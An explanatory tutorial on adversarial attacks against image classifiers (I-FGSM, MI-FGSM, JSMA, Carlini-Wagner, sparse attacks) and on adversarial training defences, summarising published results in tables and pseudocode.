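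### Transfer to other models

A change fitted closely to one network may also fail on another. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports a test of this on four ImageNet models: two copies of Inception v3 with different random initial weights, a third with a different activation function, and Inception v4. Kurakin and colleagues used one model to alter 1,000 images at an epsilon of 16, kept the altered images that fooled it, and counted how many also fooled each of the others. The transfer rate was 47% to 59% for FGSM, 30% to 46% for I-FGSM and 9% to 15% for the least-likely-class method. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the source model.

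The difference matters less to an attacker who tries every image, because I-FGSM fools the source model more often. Across all 1,000 images, the other models' error rates were 45% to 55% under FGSM and 40% to 51% under I-FGSM.

The pattern still holds in a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They crafted examples on ResNet-50 with an epsilon of 16/255, 10 steps and an alpha of 1.6/255. I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images and FGSM on 49.2%. On VGG-16, which was not used to craft the examples, I-FGSM succeeded on 36.5% and FGSM on 54.6%.

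### Adding momentum

The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), aims to transfer like FGSM while fooling the source model like I-FGSM. It keeps a running total m of past gradients and steps along the sign of that total:

mₜ₊₁ = μ × mₜ + g / (sum of the absolute values in g)

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + alpha × sign(mₜ₊₁)).

Dividing g by the sum of its absolute values gives every step's gradient equal weight, since the raw size can vary widely from step to step. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Setting μ to 0 gives ordinary I-FGSM, and setting it to 1 keeps old gradients at full weight.

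Suppose one pixel's scaled derivatives over three steps are 3, 2 and −1. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, up and down. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5 and 4, so MI-FGSM moves it up all three times. A brief reversal may reflect a quirk of the source model, and ignoring it keeps the change closer to a direction that other models share. Momentum doesn't replace a random start. In the two-feature example, the two derivatives are always equal when an attack starts from the centre, so even with momentum it stays on the diagonal, where J never exceeds 0.25.

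MI-FGSM won both attack tracks of a 2017 Google Brain competition in which entrants had to fool classifiers they could not inspect. The winning untargeted entry succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 35% for the FGSM baseline, according to Kurakin and colleagues' competition report. Momentum does not account for all of this improvement, because the winning team also attacked eight models at once by averaging their logits. A change that fools all eight is more likely to fool a ninth. The team saw no transfer in its targeted attacks.

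In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, momentum alone raised the average success rate over 13 models and defences from 27.7% to 38.3%. MEF, the best of the gradient-based methods, averaged 77.5%. It searches for regions where the loss is high and flat, so that a slightly different model is likely to be wrong there too. OPS, which computes gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, averaged 91.2%. Smaller adjustments to momentum help much less. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) presents a new version of MI-FGSM that gains one to four percentage points on models other than the source.

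These advances had far less effect on an adversarially trained network in the same benchmark. It misclassified 39.7% of images under I-FGSM, 40.6% under MI-FGSM, 47.6% under MEF and 60.9% under OPS.

### Strong white-box attacks in 2025 and 2026

An attacker who has the model's weights doesn't need examples that transfer from another model, and the simple attack with a fixed step size remains competitive if it runs for enough steps. Doldo and colleagues set the step size alpha to a quarter of epsilon and allow up to 1,000 steps per image. On 12 defended models, the median successful attack took only two or three steps, but three widely used attack libraries always ran every step without checking whether the attack had already succeeded.

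Most of the computing time goes to images that withstand the attack. Doldo and colleagues noticed that on such images the attack often loops at the edge of the budget, commonly between two points. The start at (0.05, 0.01) in the example above leads to a similar loop, but in the interior, where they saw none. With a fixed step and no momentum, an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path forever, so their program records each point and stops at the first repeat. This cut the number of steps by about 90% on four of five ImageNet models and by 42% on the fifth, without changing the measured accuracy. On two CIFAR-100 models it saved less than 2%, because few images fell into a loop. An attacker can use the saved steps for new random starts.

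Doldo and colleagues also compared their fixed-step attack with Auto-PGD, which adds momentum and adapts its step size. Their attack was stronger on five of seven models, in one case lowering accuracy to 45.0%, compared with 56.5% under Auto-PGD. Such a large gap deserves an independent check, especially since they did not tune Auto-PGD. They report Auto-PGD results only with cross-entropy loss because the alternative loss designed for it made little difference.

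Ensembles of different attacks, such as AutoAttack, are still a stricter test. Model accuracy under Doldo and colleagues' fixed-step attack was within 1 percentage point of accuracy under the ensemble on four of five ImageNet models, within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 points on CIFAR-100, so even a 1,000-step run can overstate a model's robustness by several points.

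## How to craft examples with JSMA

Unlike I-FGSM, JSMA changes only a few features, usually pushing each to the end of its range, and it steers the input towards a class the attacker has chosen. Papernot and colleagues thought changing few features would help with inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter than images.

### The algorithm

The attacker needs an image x, a target class t, a step theta and a limit on the number of pixels that may change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the procedure for raising pixels is:

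1. Start from the original image and put every pixel in the search set.
2. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
3. For every pair of pixels in the search set, add up the two derivatives of the target class's score and call the result a. Add up the two pixels' derivatives for all the other classes and call the result b.
4. Among the pairs with a above zero and b below zero, choose the one with the largest value of −a × b.
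5. Add theta to both pixels, and remove any pixel that has reached 0 or 1 from the search set.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the network assigns the target class, the number of changed pixels reaches the limit, or no suitable pair remains.

To lower pixels instead, the attacker uses a negative theta and looks for pairs with a below zero and b above zero.

Step 2 needs only two backward passes, one from the target's score and one from the sum of the other classes' scores, because JSMA uses the other classes' derivatives only as a total.

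Papernot and colleagues set theta to 1, which takes each chosen pixel straight to full intensity, because smaller steps increased the number of pixels that had to change. Each pixel then changes only once, and the search never reverses a change. But a derivative is reliable only for small changes, and turning a black pixel white is the largest change possible. JSMA doesn't check whether such a step raised the target class's score.

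### The two conditions, and why JSMA picks pairs

Papernot and colleagues first define the saliency map for single features. When the attacker plans to raise features, the score of feature i is

S(i) = (derivative of the target's score) × |sum of the other classes' derivatives|,

unless the first factor is negative or the sum inside the second is positive, in which case S(i) = 0.

The first condition rejects a feature if raising it would lower the target class's score. The second rejects a feature if raising it would increase the other classes' total score, since the target would then gain little relative to them. Because the saliency score is a product, a feature ranks high only if raising it both increases the target's score and lowers the others' total. Both conditions reverse when the attack lowers features instead.

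Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the working version of the attack looks for pairs. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a total of 0.1 for the other classes, so it narrowly fails the second condition. Another has a target derivative of −0.5 and a total of −6, so it fails the first. Added together, the pair's values are 4.5 and −5.9, which meet both conditions.

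Suppose the image also has a third pixel with derivatives 2 and −1 and a fourth with 1 and −2. Each of these passes on its own, with a score of 2. The six possible pairs score as follows:

| Pair | Target class (a) | Other classes (b) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | −0.9 | 6.3 |
| 1 and 4 | 6 | −1.9 | 11.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | −7 | 10.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5 | −8 | 4 |
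| 3 and 4 | 3 | −3 | 9 |

The best pair is the two pixels that a one-pixel search would have rejected. Larger groups could do better, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

### A network with two inputs

Papernot and colleagues illustrate the use of these derivatives with a network trained to compute logical AND. Its two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is the AND of the rounded inputs. That answer is 0 for both (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43), but the network outputs 0.11 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Since 0.95 rounds to 1, changing one input by 0.06 produces an adversarial example.

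The derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp spike between these two points. It is small when either input is near 0, so an attacker who starts from (1, 0) needs a much larger perturbation. Papernot and colleagues conclude that an attacker can use the derivatives to find which inputs and features are worth trying.

A theta of 1 would not produce an adversarial example here, because it would change (1, 0.37) to (1, 1), where the correct answer is 1. Changing a pixel by its full range is safe on handwritten digits only because a person's reading of a digit rarely depends on a single pixel.

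### Logits or probabilities

The "scores" in these formulas can be either the logits or the softmax probabilities, and the choice changes the attack considerably.

Because probabilities sum to 1, a rise in the target's probability equals the total fall in the others, so b = −a. The two conditions become one, and the score of a single feature becomes the square of its target derivative. For a pair, the score is the square of the sum of the two target derivatives. The best pair is therefore the two pixels with the largest target derivatives, and one pixel can no longer make up for a flaw in the other.

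Logits have no fixed sum, so a feature can raise or lower all of them together. The second condition can therefore exclude features that meet the first. Papernot and colleagues used logits in their original experiments because the softmax produced extreme derivative values, which made the saliency maps less accurate.

Using logits has a weakness because JSMA then counts every non-target class equally. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The logit version rejects this pixel, even though the least likely class has little chance of becoming the prediction. Suppose the true class has probability 0.7, the target 0.3 and the least likely class almost 0, and the pixel doesn't change the true class's logit. The derivative of the target's probability is then 0.3 × (10 − 0.3 × 10) = 2.1, so the probability version accepts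 the pixel.

Probabilities fail when the network is nearly certain of the true class, because the target's probability and all its derivatives are then close to zero. A defence called defensive distillation deliberately causes this. The developer trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. In both rounds, the developer divides the logits by a large constant, called the temperature, and removes it after training. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments with a temperature of 100, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without the defence. With logits this large, most derivatives of the probabilities round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

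Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, tested JSMA on a defensively distilled network. Using probabilities, JSMA fooled the network on 0.1% of MNIST images and about 5% of CIFAR-10 images. Using logits, every version they tried succeeded on at least 95% of images. Carlini and Wagner had found that the logit version failed too, and attributed this to the enlarged logits. Enlargement alone can't be the reason, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every pair's score by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The two teams' results remain in conflict. It is clearer that the defence fails against an attacker who knows about it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by a constant before the softmax and made two other small changes to JSMA. The attack then succeeded on 96.4%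 of digits and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Both the logit and probability versions of JSMA came from Papernot's team. According to Carlini and Wagner, who checked with them, the team used logits at first and switched to probabilities when it tested defensive distillation. Some later papers credit Carlini and Wagner instead, Yuan and colleagues for the probability version and Wiyatno and Xu for the logit version. A paper that reports a result for "JSMA" should therefore state whether it used logits or probabilities.

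### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network, on 30,000 MNIST images, a third of them from the test set. They tried to make LeNet misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts, and let JSMA change at most 14.5% of the pixels. JSMA changes two pixels per round, so this limit allows 56 rounds, or 112 of the 784 pixels.

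The 97.10% success rate is the share of all these attempts that reached the chosen digit. The average change of 4.02% covers only the successful attempts, and including the failures raises it to 4.44%. The attack succeeded as often on LeNet's training images as on new ones. The researchers chose the 14.5% limit after finding that a higher one barely raised the success rate.

Lowering pixel values worked less well. It succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, though the successful attempts changed slightly fewer pixels (3.62%). Papernot and colleagues suggest that this removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler explanation is that most of a digit image is already black, which leaves few pixels to lower.

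Images of 0, 2 and 8 were also hard to get misclassified, and the hardest digits to target were 1 and 7, as one might expect of an attack that can only add ink. Papernot and colleagues found that they could roughly predict the difficulty before the attack from the first saliency map, because targets were harder when a larger share of pixel pairs had a score of zero.

To check that people would still read the altered digits correctly, the researchers recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants recognised 97.4% of unaltered images as digits and named the right digit for 95.3%. With up to 14.29% of the pixels changed, the figures were about 95% and 90%. Beyond that, participants named the right digit for only 71% of images. The 14.29% threshold is 112 of the 784 pixels, the most that the attack could change.

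The study supports the claim that most of these images keep their true label. But people misread about twice as many altered images as unaltered ones, so a few of JSMA's "successes" may have become ambiguous digits. Papernot and colleagues also write that people cannot perceive the changes, but the study did not test this. Participants reported which digit they saw, not whether anything looked wrong, and white specks on a black background are easy to see. When the step size theta was smaller, between −0.7 and 0.7, participants read altered digits about as well as the originals.

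### The cost of searching pairs

JSMA scores every pair of pixels in every round, and an image with 784 pixels has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs. Papernot and colleagues still needed less than a second per image. Larger colour images have far more pairs, because each pixel has three colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and about 4.7 million pairs. A 299 × 299 colour image, the input size of Inception v3, has 268,203 values and about 36 billion pairs. Carlini and Wagner give the work per round as 2^36, or about 69 billion, which is close to the number of pairs if each is counted twice.

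Choosing one pixel at a time, as in the general form of Papernot and colleagues' algorithm, would take less computation, but Carlini and Wagner report that JSMA's success rate "falls off dramatically" without the pair search. They therefore recorded both versions of JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image, so the 0% in their results means the attack was too slow to run.

This is fair for the logit version, because a one-pixel search misses combinations like the first two pixels in the table above. But for the probability version, the best pair is always the two best single pixels, which an attacker can find by sorting 268,203 numbers, so that version could have run on ImageNet. It might still have done badly, because with 1,000 classes the probability of a randomly chosen target is usually tiny, and so are its derivatives.

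### Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds to them. Carlini and Wagner's attack works the other way round:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and use a strong l2 attack to find an adversarial example.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of the attack's objective, which estimates how much that pixel contributed.
3. Return the pixel that contributed least to its original value and fix it there.
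4. Run the l2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, and repeat until it fails.

The attack returns the last successful example. Replacing step 2 with a rule that fixes the pixel with the smallest change led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The attack also adjusts the values of the remaining pixels in every round, whereas JSMA with a theta of 1 changes each selected pixel only once.

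Carlini and Wagner compared the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They set no limit on the number of changes and reported the average for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest one:

| Attack | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's l0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
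| JSMA with logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA with probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

Nearly every attack succeeded on every image, but the attacks differed in how much they had to change. With a random target, JSMA changed about three times as many pixels on MNIST and at least four times as many on CIFAR-10. JSMA's MNIST averages are also higher than the average of 32 pixels in Papernot and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Papernot's team stopped at 112 pixels and averaged only the successes, which left out the hardest cases.

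On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack always reached a randomly chosen target class, with 410 changes on average. JSMA's one remaining advantage was speed. After Carlini and Wagner optimised an existing JSMA program, it ran two to ten times as fast as their own attack.

Papernot and colleagues had earlier run JSMA on a blank image and found that when the target class was 0, 2, 3 or 5, the output clearly looked like that digit. They took this as a sign that saliency maps find features relevant to the class. Carlini and Wagner's attack got a blank image classified as every digit with fewer changes, and none of the results looked like a digit, so an efficient attack evidently doesn't need to produce anything a person would recognise.

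### Untargeted and weighted versions

Several later variants keep JSMA's greedy search but change its goal or the options it considers. Wiyatno and Xu's untargeted version lowers the true class's score and stops once the model predicts any wrong label. To raise pixel values, it uses the saliency map that JSMA uses to lower them, with the true class in place of the target. Their second variant, maximal JSMA, considers every class and both raising and lowering pixels in each round, then changes the highest-scoring pair of pixels. It also records past changes so that it doesn't raise a pixel and later lower it.

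Wiyatno and Xu tested these variants on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The following averages are for the probability versions on undefended networks, with a theta of 1:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, easiest target | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Untargeted JSMA | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Maximal JSMA | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

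Maximal JSMA changed fewer features on MNIST but more on the other two datasets. Its main advantage is convenience, because the untargeted versions need only one run. To get the figures in the first row, the researcher has to run a separate attack for each of the nine wrong classes and keep the best result.

With logits, the untargeted versions needed far fewer features. On MNIST, ordinary JSMA needed 52 even for its easiest target, compared with 20 for untargeted JSMA and 15.3 for maximal JSMA.

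Wiyatno and Xu also tried a theta of 0.1 and limited the change to each feature to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, maximal JSMA then changed 23.3 features instead of 17.4, but the Euclidean length of the change fell from 2.16 to 0.54. An attacker who wants the change to be hard to see may prefer this to changing as few features as possible.

*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) addresses the problem of unlikely rival classes. Its weighted version multiplies each rival class's derivative by that class's probability, so a rise in a very unlikely class has little effect. A second version, named after the Taylor expansion, also accounts for how far each feature can still move. Ordinary JSMA ignores this, so it gives a pixel at 0.9, which can rise by only 0.1, the same score as a black pixel with the same derivatives. Both versions work with logits or probabilities, and with or without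 a target class.

### The strongest sparse attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers comparing sparse attacks today mostly leave out JSMA. The leading methods are Sparse-RS, Sparse-PGD and σ-zero, all of which can undo a bad choice of pixel.

Sparse-RS is a black-box attack that uses no derivatives. As *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes it, each step swaps some of the changed pixels for randomly chosen ones, sets every colour value of the new pixels to a random extreme, and keeps the result only if it brings the image closer to a wrong label. JSMA instead uses derivatives to choose a change and accepts it without checking. The paper's new attack combines the two, using gradients to propose changes and the loss to decide whether to keep them.

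*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) splits the change to an image into a value for every pixel and a mask that selects which pixels change. The attack updates the values using the sign of the gradient, as in I-FGSM. For the mask, it keeps a continuous score for each pixel, updates the scores by gradient ascent, and selects the highest-scoring pixels up to the budget. If the selection stays the same for three steps and the network still classifies the image correctly, the attack draws new random scores.

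Zhong and Liu also combined two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS into an ensemble, Sparse-AutoAttack, which runs each attack for up to 10,000 steps. An image counts as robust only if all three fail. They tested it on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with changes to at most 20 of the 1,024 pixels. The table gives the accuracy that remained on an ordinary network, one trained against l-infinity attacks and one trained against Sparse-PGD:

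| Attack | Ordinary | l-infinity training | Sparse-PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 87.4% | 89.8% |
| SparseFool | 17.5% | 52.6% | 88.3% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 0.0% | 9.0% | 81.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 0.0% | 6.1% | 61.8% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 0.0% | 5.3% | 61.7% |

SparseFool changed far fewer pixels than JSMA in Modas and colleagues' tests, but here it missed most of the adversarial examples that the newer attacks found on the two defended networks, partly because it doesn't work to a fixed budget. More seriously, a developer who tested the network in the last column only with Sparse-PGD, the attack used to train it, would have overestimated its robust accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

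*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) searches for the smallest number of feature changes that causes a misclassification, without a fixed budget. The l0 count has no useful gradient because each feature's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the feature changes. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth count in which a change of size d contributes d² / (d² + 0.001), so a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a feature and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack follows the gradient of the classification loss plus this count, and after each step it resets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the network misclassifies the example, to make the change sparser, and lowers it while the network classifies the example correctly.

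On an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, σ-zero needed to alter a median of five colour values to change the label. The closest rival among attacks that minimise the number of changes needed seven, and took 232 seconds per image compared with 1.2 for σ-zero. Cinà and colleagues report that, under fixed budgets, σ-zero beat Sparse-RS, Sparse-PGD and an older method in 17 of 18 configurations. Some margins were small, and their results include another narrow loss, on one MNIST model with a budget of 24 features, where Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.9% of images and σ-zero on 98.1%.

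The comparison with Sparse-PGD also depends on what counts as one change. Cinà and colleagues count each colour value separately, while Zhong and Liu count a pixel once even if all three of its colours change. A budget of 20 pixels therefore allows up to 60 colour values, so results from the two papers are not comparable. Sparse-PGD is designed for whole pixels, so a test on separate colour values may understate its performance.

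*AttackBench* (2024) ranks gradient-based attacks more broadly. It gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes and scores it by how close it comes to the best result that any of the attacks achieved. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero clearly beat the other l0 attacks and came close to that best result. Cinà led both the AttackBench and σ-zero projects, so an independent replication would be useful.

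Other recent work has extended sparse attacks to groups of pixels. *Sparse-PGD* includes versions that change whole rows, columns or small patches, and *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a smoothed l0 count to limit the number of values, pixels or groups changed. *USAD* (2026), a study of adversarial input detection, uses Sparse-PGD for its l0 tests, with budgets from 10 to 100 pixels.

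For a defence against changes to a few features, the sensible test today is Sparse-AutoAttack together with σ-zero, adapted to count changes in the same way. JSMA is still useful as a quick first check, but a model that withstands it may fail against both of the other attacks.

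## How to train on adversarial examples

A developer can craft adversarial examples once, against a finished model, and add them to the training set, or craft new ones against the current weights at every update. The field now uses "adversarial training" to mean only the second method, which is also the only one of the two that gives much protection against a white-box attacker.

### The two procedures

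Static adversarial augmentation works like this:

```
train an old network on the clean training set
for each training image x with label y:
    x' = I-FGSM(old network, x, y, epsilon)
    add (x', y) to the training set
train a new network on the enlarged set
```

Adversarial training moves the attack inside the training loop:

```
start with random weights
repeat until the stopping point:
    draw a batch of training images with their labels
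    for each image x with label y in the batch:
        x' = I-FGSM(current network, x, y, epsilon)
    compute the loss on the pairs (x', y)
    update the weights once to lower that loss
```

In both procedures the altered image keeps the label of the original. JSMA could take the place of I-FGSM in either one.

A toy case shows why a fixed set of examples is not enough. Suppose each image has three features. In class A, colour is 0.5, texture is 0.5 and shape is 1, and in class B all three have the opposite sign. An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.6. The old network classifies images only by the sign of the colour, so I-FGSM moves the colour of a class A image from 0.5 to −0.1 and does not change texture or shape, since their derivatives are zero.

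A new network could rely only on texture and still label every clean and altered image in the enlarged training set correctly. But an attacker who computes that network's own gradient can move the texture from 0.5 to −0.1, which makes the network misclassify every image. Adversarial training would have produced these examples as soon as the network began to rely on texture. The loss would then have stayed high until the network relied on shape, which the attacker can lower only to 0.4.

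### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over changes δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In adversarial training, the attack searches for the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss (the inner maximum), and training adjusts the model parameters θ to minimize that loss (the outer minimum). Static augmentation fixes each δ in advance, so the perturbations aren't updated when θ changes.

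For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst l-infinity change lowers every margin by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training is ordinary training with that amount subtracted from each margin. Deep networks have no such formula, so the developer runs PGD instead.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that gradient descent can lower the maximum loss over allowed changes to the input. Each step finds the worst change, holds it fixed, and takes the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights. A small weight update also shifts the worst change, but near a maximum that shift hardly affects the loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during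 training.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also tested how well PGD solves the inner maximization problem, by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The paper therefore conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only gradients. This was somewhat too optimistic, since ensembles of different attacks still find errors that long PGD runs miss. A low training loss also doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss.

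### Choices the developer has to make

The perturbation budget, epsilon, should be the largest change that does not alter an image's true label. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7 on a 0 to 1 scale. An attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could really reach that accuracy.

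Whether epsilon should vary during training depends on the attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained with a one-step attack and found that a network trained at one epsilon resisted only attacks at that epsilon. They therefore drew a new value between 0 and 16 for each image, with small values more likely. Mądry and colleagues kept epsilon fixed but used PGD, and their networks did at least as well against attacks with a smaller epsilon. This makes sense because PGD can change each pixel by any amount up to epsilon, while a one-step attack changes nearly every pixel by the full epsilon.

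Mądry and colleagues ran the attack for 7 steps of size 2 with an epsilon of 8 on CIFAR-10, and for 40 steps of size 0.01 with an epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST. They used only one random start per image because each image gets a new start on the next pass through the data.

The batch may consist entirely of adversarial examples, as in Mądry and colleagues' work, or keep some clean images. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of every 32 images and gave each altered image a weight of 0.3, so the altered ones made up 23% of the total weight. They kept both kinds in one batch because their network used batch normalisation, which rescales signals using averages over the batch (a later method, AdvProp, normalises the two kinds separately). Their results on ImageNet under a one-step attack with an epsilon of 16 were:

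| Adversarial images per batch of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial images per batch provide most of the gain in robustness, and using more than 16 mainly lowers clean accuracy. The attack was weak, so the same proportions may not suit PGD.

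A warm-up on clean images is optional. Kurakin and colleagues used 10,000 clean updates, mostly so that several experiments could share a starting point. Delaying adversarial training for longer, up to 40,000 updates, reduced accuracy on adversarial examples by as much as 4 points under large perturbation budgets and barely changed accuracy on clean images.

The stopping point matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The developer should hold out some training images, attack them with PGD at regular intervals during training, and keep the weights that classify the attacked images most accurately.

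### What it costs

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, and so does the weight update. Training with a K-step attack therefore takes about K + 1 forward-backward passes per update (11 for K = 10), compared with 1 for ordinary training.

The timings in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) fit this rule closely. An epoch (one pass through the training data) on CIFAR-10 took 105 seconds with 7-step PGD, which needs 8 passes per update, and 25 seconds with a one-step attack, which needs 2. "Free" adversarial training, an earlier method, uses the same backward pass to update both the image and the weights, and took 13 seconds per epoch. But it needs more epochs, because it repeats each batch several times to build up the attack.

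The one-step method took 6 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, while PGD and "free" training took about 17 minutes each. Mądry and colleagues' original training code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, with a different network. The faster attack accounts for only a threefold speedup. Most of the rest probably came from a learning rate that rises and then falls and from lower-precision arithmetic. These standard techniques cut PGD training from 205 epochs to 10 and made each epoch faster.

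The amount of computation adversarial training required was a serious obstacle on ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training at that scale, which ran on 53 workers in parallel. Two years later, Wong and colleagues used a one-step attack to train an ImageNet classifier in 12 hours on four graphics cards. Its robust accuracy was 43% at an epsilon of 2/255.

### One-step training on ImageNet, and label leaking

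Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 study was the first to apply adversarial training to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 on 50 machines for about 150,000 updates, crafting examples with a single step towards the least likely class. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point, from 78.4% to 77.6%. The results at an epsilon of 16 were as follows:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
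| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| I-FGSM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The network became robust to the attack it trained on and to other one-step attacks, but I-FGSM fooled it about as often as before. The researchers also tried training on iterative examples, which took a lot of compute and brought no benefit. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

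Kurakin and colleagues chose the least likely class because a network trained and tested on plain FGSM examples scored higher on attacked images (88.7%) than on clean ones (76.6%) at an epsilon of 8. They call this label leaking, because the network learns to infer the true label from the pattern that FGSM leaves in the image. Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the attack.

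Label leaking may not fully explain the effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with an attack that doesn't use the true label. In some of its trained networks, the gradient at the attacked image pointed slightly against the gradient at the original image. A full-sized step could then overshoot and lower the loss, which would help the classifier even if no label information leaked.

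Crafting FGSM examples with the predicted label doesn't work for training, although Kurakin and colleagues advise it for testing. In a comparison under FGSM at an epsilon of 16, a network trained on such examples scored 40.0%, hardly better than the 36.7% of an undefended network. A network trained on examples crafted towards the least likely class scored 72.2%.

### Why one-step training fails, and ensemble adversarial training

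A network can reach a low loss on one-step adversarial examples by becoming robust. It can also do so through a form of gradient masking, in which the loss surface curves so sharply around each image that a single gradient no longer points towards changes that would fool the network.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that adversarial training had weakened the one-step attack more than it had strengthened the ImageNet classifier from the 2016 study. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. It caused an error rate of 26.6% on the trained network, but adding a random first step, as in R+FGSM, raised this to 64.8%. Examples crafted on the trained network were also worse at fooling other, undefended networks.

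Their remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which each batch draws its adversarial examples either from the current network or from one of several fixed networks trained earlier. The current network's weights don't affect the examples from the fixed networks, so changing the shape of its own loss surface doesn't weaken them. The developer can also compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance, so the method takes less computation than ordinary adversarial training.

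Tramèr and colleagues tested this with 20 transfer attacks crafted on networks that took no part in the training, and reported the most damaging attack for each model. The table gives error rates on ImageNet at an epsilon of 16:

| Network and training | Clean error | Error under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 40.8% |
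| Inception v3, ensemble of three | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 27.0% |

The method works well against an attacker who can't see the weights. Under white-box iterative attacks, the error rates were about the same with the ensemble as without it, as we would expect from the toy case of colour and texture when the examples come from fixed networks.

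The Inception ResNet v2 model came first in an early round of the 2017 Google Brain competition, and many later entries built on it. The competition's winning defence did very well on average but scored only 11.8% against some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, combined random changes to the image with Tramèr and colleagues' model.

### PGD training

PGD training gave the first substantial protection against white-box iterative attacks on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained at an epsilon of 8, scored as follows:

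| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

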